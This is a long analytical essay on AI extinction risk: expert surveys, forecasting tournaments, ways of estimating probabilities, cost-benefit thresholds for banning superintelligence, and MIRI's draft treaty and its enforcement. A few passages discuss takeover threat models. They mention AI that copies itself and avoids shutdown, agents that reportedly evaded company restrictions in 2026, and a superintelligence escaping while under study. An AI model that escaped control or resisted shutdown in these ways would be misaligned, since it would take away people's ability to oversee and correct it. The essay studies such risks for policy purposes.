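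The question about losing control of AI had the highest median, but it should have had a lower one than the question about AI ruining humanity in any way, because losing control is only one of those ways. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned respondents at random, and the same gap had appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years did not change the median, which suggests that many respondents were reporting a general sense of danger.

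Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates first read the odds of other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, Katja Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

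None of the four questions is about extinction alone. A researcher who expected humans to live comfortably under machine control, as Samuel Butler did in 1863, could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. Grace acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of the totals. Reports that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore go beyond what the survey found.

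Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace answers that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. That is good evidence that activists did not inflate the result, though an estimate from someone who has barely considered a subject isn't worth much. The survey refutes the idea that hardly anyone in the field takes the danger seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the danger is.

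AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but in October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon". Smaller groups have since given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, on a question close to the first one in the table, to which the organisers had added a note about AI development continuing unimpeded. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Neither group represents researchers in general, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject and people who consider the danger remote seldom make a career of AI safety.

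### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tried to improve on surveys by having participants debate one another. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people. About half were specialists in various dangers, and half were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

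Members of the same group also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI specialists gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is not evidence about opinion in general. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. The two groups held regular calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The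 sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

"Existential catastrophe" was defined narrowly here, as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A world of eight billion powerless people would not count, although it would under the AI Impacts questions. The gap between the groups varied considerably with the outcome and the period.

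| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
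| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and they were nearly equally worried about the next thousand years. They differed mainly over what would happen soon after it arrived. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of this disagreement, because the groups also disagreed widely about whether AI would kill most people.

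Each group could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

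Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three said this was because the danger had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public. Such a forecast therefore includes a guess about what governments will do. If a forecaster's estimate is low because they expect strict laws, a government can't use that estimate as a reason not to pass those laws.

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which makes it possible to see how their views change. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's first revision of the forecasts it made in summer 2025 about AI's overall impact on society. One of the panel's earlier results was easy to misread. Experts predicted that 23% of the panel would later pick a "rapid" scenario of progress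 by 2030 as the closest match. The institute's wording made this look like a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected it after critics pointed this out.

### Multiplying the steps

Some people build their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For six premises, A₁ to A₆, the rule is:

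P(all six) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₆ given A₁ to A₅)

Joe Carlsmith's argument, which David Thorstad attacked, has six premises. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 80% puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.8⁶, or about 26%, while one who gives each 50% gets about 1.6%. Each reader might find the other's view of any single premise reasonable, yet one thinks catastrophe about 17 times as likely as the other does. In 2021, Carlsmith's own figures came to about 5% by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

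The product is the probability of only one route to disaster, so treating it as the whole risk makes the estimate too low. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that people destroy humanity with weapons that AI helped them design, whatever happens on the first route. The total rises from 26% to about 30% for the first reader, and from 1.6% to about 6.5% for the second. Leaving out a route therefore causes a proportionally larger error for people who think the main one is unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki object to using one multiplication for every route, because a factor such as the system's autonomy is essential to some routes and almost irrelevant to others.

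Ignoring the links between premises can make an estimate too low or too high. If six premises each have a 50% chance of being true but are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 50%, not 1.6%. Real premises are less tightly linked, but if alignment is very hard, developers are also more likely to release a misaligned system by mistake. A link can also lower the combined probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will seek power and, on average, a 50% chance that people will fail to stop a dangerous system. Multiplying gives 25%. But if open power-seeking would alarm governments so much that the chance of failure fell to 20%, the correct figure is 10%.

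Even a careful multiplication of probabilities doesn't show how unsure someone is about each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, someone might think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 16%. The average is about 1.7%, but this person is sure that the true risk is either much lower or much higher.

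### What would have to go right

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive, and they call each answer a "survival story". In one, some scientific obstacle keeps AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, which they call a cultural plateau, people ban the dangerous research. If AI does become that powerful, people might still survive because its goals do not lead it to destroy them, or because they can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

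Everyone dies only if all four stories fail. A reader who gives each story a 50% chance of failing, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With an 80% chance for each, the result is about 41%. The number of steps a writer chooses also affects the result. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" whenever they are unsure will get 6% from the four stories and 1.6% from the six premises. This is a reason to try both methods, since very different answers mean that at least one is wrong.

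A single story can also depend on many conditions. Alignment must work for every sufficiently powerful system that anyone builds, and a ban must hold in every country that could break it. In the follow-up study, sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while one concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

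Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents* that the stories are linked. Even a temporary ban would give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight, making those stories more likely to succeed. But success in one story can also hurt another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small accidents might make a ban less likely, because the public would not see the harm that could persuade it to support one.

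### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

An inductive estimate relies on similar past events. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of many similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

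A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor show that you can't tell from a forecaster's record, even a good one, whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

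The result concerns very small probabilities. Under the first rule, the number of forecasts needed to expose a forecaster grows with the fourth power of 1/floor, where the floor is the lowest probability the forecaster ever gives. Exposing someone who never went below 10% would take something like 10,000 forecasts. No tournament has scored anywhere near that many for one person, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice about larger estimates too.

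They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but they don't examine those reasons, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. They think governments should choose measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

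Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing. "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future," she writes, whether or not anyone states the guess. A government that lets companies carry on has in effect judged that the danger is small enough, or that acting would do more harm. Refusing to write down a probability makes that judgement harder to challenge.

A reader made a related point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. This is a fair criticism, and their argument is stronger without that claim. It then rests on the principle that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Prohibitionists would put the burden of justification on developers rather than the state, so they can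 reject this principle without disputing any of the estimates.

The estimates are too unstable to support a law that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%. An official who relied on them would partly be choosing which group of experts to trust. The estimates are more useful when forecasters explain their reasoning, because others can then see which premise they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

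### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered shorter-term questions, some of which have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about clean technology, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not cautious about everything new. Across the whole set, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends.

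The tournament's results don't support trusting the specialists' 3% chance of extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The four questions about AI are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could have made the forecasts on all of them wrong.

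The record does weaken one reason for giving a low estimate. Some sceptics in the follow-up study thought AI would not become dangerous enough to wipe out humanity by 2100, and their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450. Anyone whose estimate depended on such slow progress should now raise it. But a mathematics score gives much less reason to change an estimate based on doubts that AI could kill everyone or that it will have harmful aims, since AI could improve faster than almost anyone expected and still do what people ask.

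### What would change the estimates

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would take this as evidence for arguments they had considered theoretical. If evaluators looked for these abilities for years and did not find them, the concerned group would worry less. The researchers calculated that settling this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

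The OpenAI agents that evaded the company's restrictions in 2026 showed something like part of this. But the full test also requires surviving a determined attempt at shutdown, which is harder than escaping unnoticed.

Otherwise, the two groups would learn from different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds and whether major powers went to war. The sceptics named a change of view among superforecasters, the development of weapons that could cause extinction, and AI heavily influencing the result of a democratic election. They would also become more worried after two AI disasters with large and rising numbers of deaths. Neither group expected to learn much from faster economic growth or from AI that could write academic papers and popular apps by itself, so impressive new products may do little to resolve the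 dispute.

Small estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates must equal their present one. A larger rise would have to come as a surprise. Many sceptics would need to see a disaster, or a demonstration close to one, before raising their estimates that much, and a cautious government would try to prevent both.

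## How much risk of extinction would justify a ban?

People who agree on the chance that AI will kill everyone can still disagree about a ban, because they weigh that chance against different things. Some count deaths, while others count years of life, wealth or people not yet born. Some think nobody may impose such a risk at all. How to estimate that chance is a separate dispute.

### What a year of delay costs

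The simplest calculation counts only people now alive and treats every death as equally bad. Delaying advanced AI costs the lives it would have saved in the meantime but lowers the chance that everyone dies. The delay is worth its cost if:

r × N > T × D

Here r is the reduction in the probability of extinction, N is the world's population, T is the length of the delay in years, and D is the number of deaths that advanced AI would have prevented each year.

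Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) puts the 2025 population at about 8.2 billion and deaths that year at 63 million. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, D is 31.5 million. Each year of delay must then cut the risk by 31.5 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

| Risk that the delay removes | Longest delay worth its cost |
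|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 26 years |
| 5 percentage points | 13 years |
| 1 percentage point | 2.6 years |
| 0.01 percentage points | 9.5 days |

By this standard, the 20-year halt that Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points. A 90-day delay, the longest standard wait in Amodei's plan, would have to reduce it by about 0.1 percentage points.

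The figures for population and deaths are reliable, although the United Nations expects yearly deaths to rise. The assumption that AI could prevent half of those deaths is a guess. If it could prevent all of them, the bar would be about 0.8 percentage points a year, and if it could prevent a tenth, about 0.08. The right share also depends on what the ban covers. If it stopped only superintelligence, D should include only the deaths that superintelligence could prevent and weaker AI could not. A slow rollout of new treatments makes less difference than it might seem, because a year's delay pushes back every later cure by a year, however soon the first would have come.

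The sum leaves out the illness and poverty that AI might relieve, the harm it might do short of extinction, and other catastrophes it might prevent or cause. The value of r is an assumption, and a ban might not lower the risk at all. The sum also counts a 90-year-old's death the same as a child's. It can't be used to evaluate a permanent ban, because everyone now alive will eventually die either way. Marc Andreessen's accusation of murder leaves out the deaths a ban might prevent.

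### Counting years of life

Extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person, whereas most people who die in a normal year are old. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing 315 million years of life, while extinction would mean losing 328 billion. A year's delay would then be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, rather than the 0.4 required when counting lives. Counting years therefore favours longer delays, unless AI could make lives very much longer.

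Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers that possibility. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by pointing out that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, from age and disease. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If it kept everybody's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance x of killing everyone satisfied:

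(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would pose that choice if no later Congress repealed it, but most campaigners would let people build superintelligence once it was safe. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. He assumes that research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

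(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch superintelligence when the risk falls to about 19%. They would wait 9.4 years if the risk started at 50%, and eight months if it started at 20%.

Those short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that a life expectancy of 40 years means a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. The world's actual death rate is about 0.8%, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. If the same formula uses the actual rate, people should launch once the risk falls to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to roughly ten years. This makes his case for hurrying much weaker, but his 97%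 limit doesn't change, since it depends only on life expectancy.

With lives this long, the calculation is again close to a count of deaths. A person who dies while waiting for AI and a person killed by it both lose about 1,400 years, so a year's delay is justified only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about the share of people who die that year.

Bostrom also tests other assumptions. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Prohibitionists would say the pause comes too late, because a superintelligence might escape while people are studying it.

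He does not present this as his whole view. Replying online to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. Another pointed out that a badly aligned or badly governed AI might make life worse than death, a possibility that counting years of life leaves out.

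In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that Bostrom's figures reflect what people want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom agrees that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left, so a theory that only adds up years leaves out something they care about.

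### Wealth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger people should accept in return for wealth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that might kill everyone in any year it runs. People should keep it running as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. A year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard American figures, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6%, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, and people should carry on. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop at once.

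As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. So even at 1%, they should eventually stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling closes half of the remaining gap between a person's wellbeing and its maximum. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

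A second version of the model is closer to the decision about a ban. Here the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and they should refuse if it exceeds a cut-off, δ*:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is the total wellbeing of everyone alive now or in the future, with later years counting for less. Jones works out the cut-off for an AI that brings 10% growth and for one that immediately makes people infinitely rich. In each case he also considers the effect of AI halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

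| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little risk, because on Jones's figures an average American's wellbeing today is already 6 on a scale that cannot go above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would in time provide half the value of the remaining point anyway, so the cut-off is half of one-seventh, or 7.1%. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so halving the death rate raises the cut-off a lot.

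The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not much healthier should refuse a 5% risk if γ is 2 or more. The acceptable risk also differs between people, so a single threshold for the world would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Jones points out that the poor have more to gain from extra consumption and so have reason to accept more risk than the rich. Bostrom similarly thinks the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young.

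Jones's cut-offs, like Bostrom's 97%, rest on the assumption that people must adopt the AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added progress on safety to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people should pay to make AI safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Jones is writing about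 safety spending, but the same valuation applies to the cost of a ban. A ban that removed one percentage point of risk would be worth it even if it cost Americans a full year's output.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a year's delay does more good than harm if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three in a billion.

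Waiting is also dangerous, because nuclear war or an engineered plague could end the same long future while people were making AI safe. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against the danger from AI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, delay is worthwhile only while each year of it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is far above three in a billion, but well below the 0.4 in the count of living people.

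In Jones's model, caring more about the future can justify either more caution or less. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth on offer, giving later years much more weight lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would gain the extra years. But this increase depends on the choice being now or never. If people could get the same long lives later at less risk, future generations would have good reason to want them to wait.

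The argument for protecting 10¹⁶ future people could justify sacrifices that few voters would accept. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Häggström is sympathetic to the argument about future people, but now considers it unnecessary when everyone alive is at risk.

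### Precaution, consent and irreversibility

Some people would reject a high risk of extinction even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, and one basis for doing so is the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this modest version of the principle, a lack of proof that AI is dangerous would not justify delaying a ban, but someone would still have to show that the ban was cost-effective.

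A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its developers show that it is safe. It sets no numerical threshold and puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Future of Life Institute's proposal does. The usual objection is that it forbids too much. A ban might also end in catastrophe, for instance if secret military projects replaced public ones, so the principle could forbid both the technology and the ban. It therefore needs a rule for comparing dangers, which will probably have to consider how likely each one is.

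Physicists faced a version of this problem before the first nuclear test in July 1945, when some of them investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. Häggström points out that in their report, dated the following year, they still called further work "highly desirable". A strict precautionary rule would have stopped the test, and the physicists would have lost little except wartime months by checking for longer.

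One objection is that not everyone has consented to the risk. A patient can agree to dangerous surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Bostrom wrote that a person can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation cannot show that anyone has the right to act on it.

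If the demand for consent were taken literally, every person on Earth would have a veto. Häggström accepts that this would prohibit nearly any project that affects many people, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That would still put the minority at risk without their consent. Sick people might object that a ban also imposes something on them, since it stops others from developing cures. But killing someone is morally different from failing to save them, and most people think killing needs a much stronger justification.

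People impose small risks on one another without asking, for example whenever they drive. Existing safety rules are one guide to how small such risks should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. A frontier developer whose work carried a 1% chance of killing everyone this year would exceed that limit a hundredfold.

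The scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits. He calls this number a "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A government that licensed models one by one would therefore need to set a far lower limit for each or limit their combined risk.

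Extinction, unlike a ban, can't be reversed, which is a further reason to wait. Jones notes that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a similar result, that it can be best to delay adopting technologies with large benefits and partly irreversible harms. Waiting is valuable because it gives researchers time to learn about the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, and five years of research would reveal which. Launching now would lead to 820 million deaths on average. Waiting five years would lead to about 160 million, by the earlier count. If the risk turned out to be 20%, another 20 years of delay would add 630 million deaths, but that would happen only half the time, so the average total from waiting is about 475 million.

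If the research would reveal nothing, the five years would be wasted. Delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it, and Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. The argument is therefore stronger for a ban with a research programme and a clear way to end it than for an indefinite one.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a loss can lead to absurd results when the loss is vast enough. In Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky named in 2007, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward by magic. The man doesn't believe it, but however small he thinks the chance is, the stranger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics say fear of extinction works the same way, since a person who invokes enough future lives can justify any sacrifice.

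The objection fails if the risk of extinction is 10%. People can refuse to play Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers without relying on exotic decision theory or believing in trillions of descendants. At that risk, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 820 million.

Even a 1% risk of extinction is too high to dismiss as unlikely. People buy insurance and wear seat belts against less likely dangers, and a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to an expected loss of 82 million lives. Delaying AI could still do more harm than that, but this would be an ordinary policy disagreement about how much harm the delay would do.

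At 0.01%, the expected loss is 820,000 lives, and safety regulators routinely deal with risks this small. But if only people alive today count, avoiding that loss would justify a delay of just nine or ten days. An expected-value case for a long ban would have to include future generations. If 10¹⁶ future people count, removing a 0.01% risk would justify more than 30,000 years of delay, and the reasoning begins to resemble Pascal's mugging. It is also hard to distinguish an estimate this small from one ten times larger or smaller.

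Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths deserve serious weight, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden based on that calculation alone. The same caution applies to a ban that would barely change the risk, even if the risk itself were 10%, because what matters is the chance that the ban prevents extinction. A campaigner would face this objection if they relied on Bostrom's 2013 argument that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives.

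### The threshold each view implies

The thresholds below are the lowest risks that would justify a ban, if the ban removed the whole risk while it lasted.

| Moral view | Ten-year ban | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Count deaths among people now alive, half of them preventable | About 4% | No answer, since everyone now alive dies eventually |
| Count years of life, with ten more for each person AI saves | About 1% | About 11% |
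| Count years of life, with lives of 1,400 years | About 7%, or 22% with Bostrom's death rate | 97% |
| Weigh 10% growth against survival, with γ at 2 or 3 | Outside Jones's model | 2% to 5%, or 26% to 29% if AI halves the death rate |
| Count future generations equally | About 1%, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year | Depends on whether humanity could last as long without superintelligence |
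| Require consent | Any risk people have not accepted, or about 0.01% a year by the British standard | The same |
| Apply strong precaution | Any serious risk that developers cannot rule out | The same, for as long as they cannot |

On most of these views, a 5% risk, the median answer to most of the AI Impacts questions, would justify a ten-year ban, but not for someone who expects superintelligence to let people live for 1,400 years. A 10% risk would justify a ten-year ban on every test in the table except the one that uses Bostrom's death rate. A permanent ban is much harder to justify by counting years of life, because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence even if someone later finds a safe way to build it.

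## Could a ban be enforced, and would it make people safer?

A ban is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction. It could lower that risk if every country able to build superintelligence joined, and if members could catch and stop anyone who cheated. A ban that restrained only careful developers might leave people no safer, or put them in more danger.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles and explains the reasoning behind each. The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto.

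The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restrictions |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers submit code and data in advance and use only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree |
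| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train larger ones. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can tell in advance how much training would make a model dangerous.

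To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and power readings to look for forbidden training, and would rerun some of the jobs operators had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does.

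Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²², which nobody would monitor, in a little over six. Governments would have to watch ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A different approach to AI might not need special chips at all.

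The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let people train it across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits on computing power from becoming useless.

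The treaty would have no end date. Countries might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on a method that worked. That could take decades.

### Enforcement by force

If a country tried to build superintelligence, treaty members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even if that country had never signed the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, attack only what was needed to halt the project, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked.

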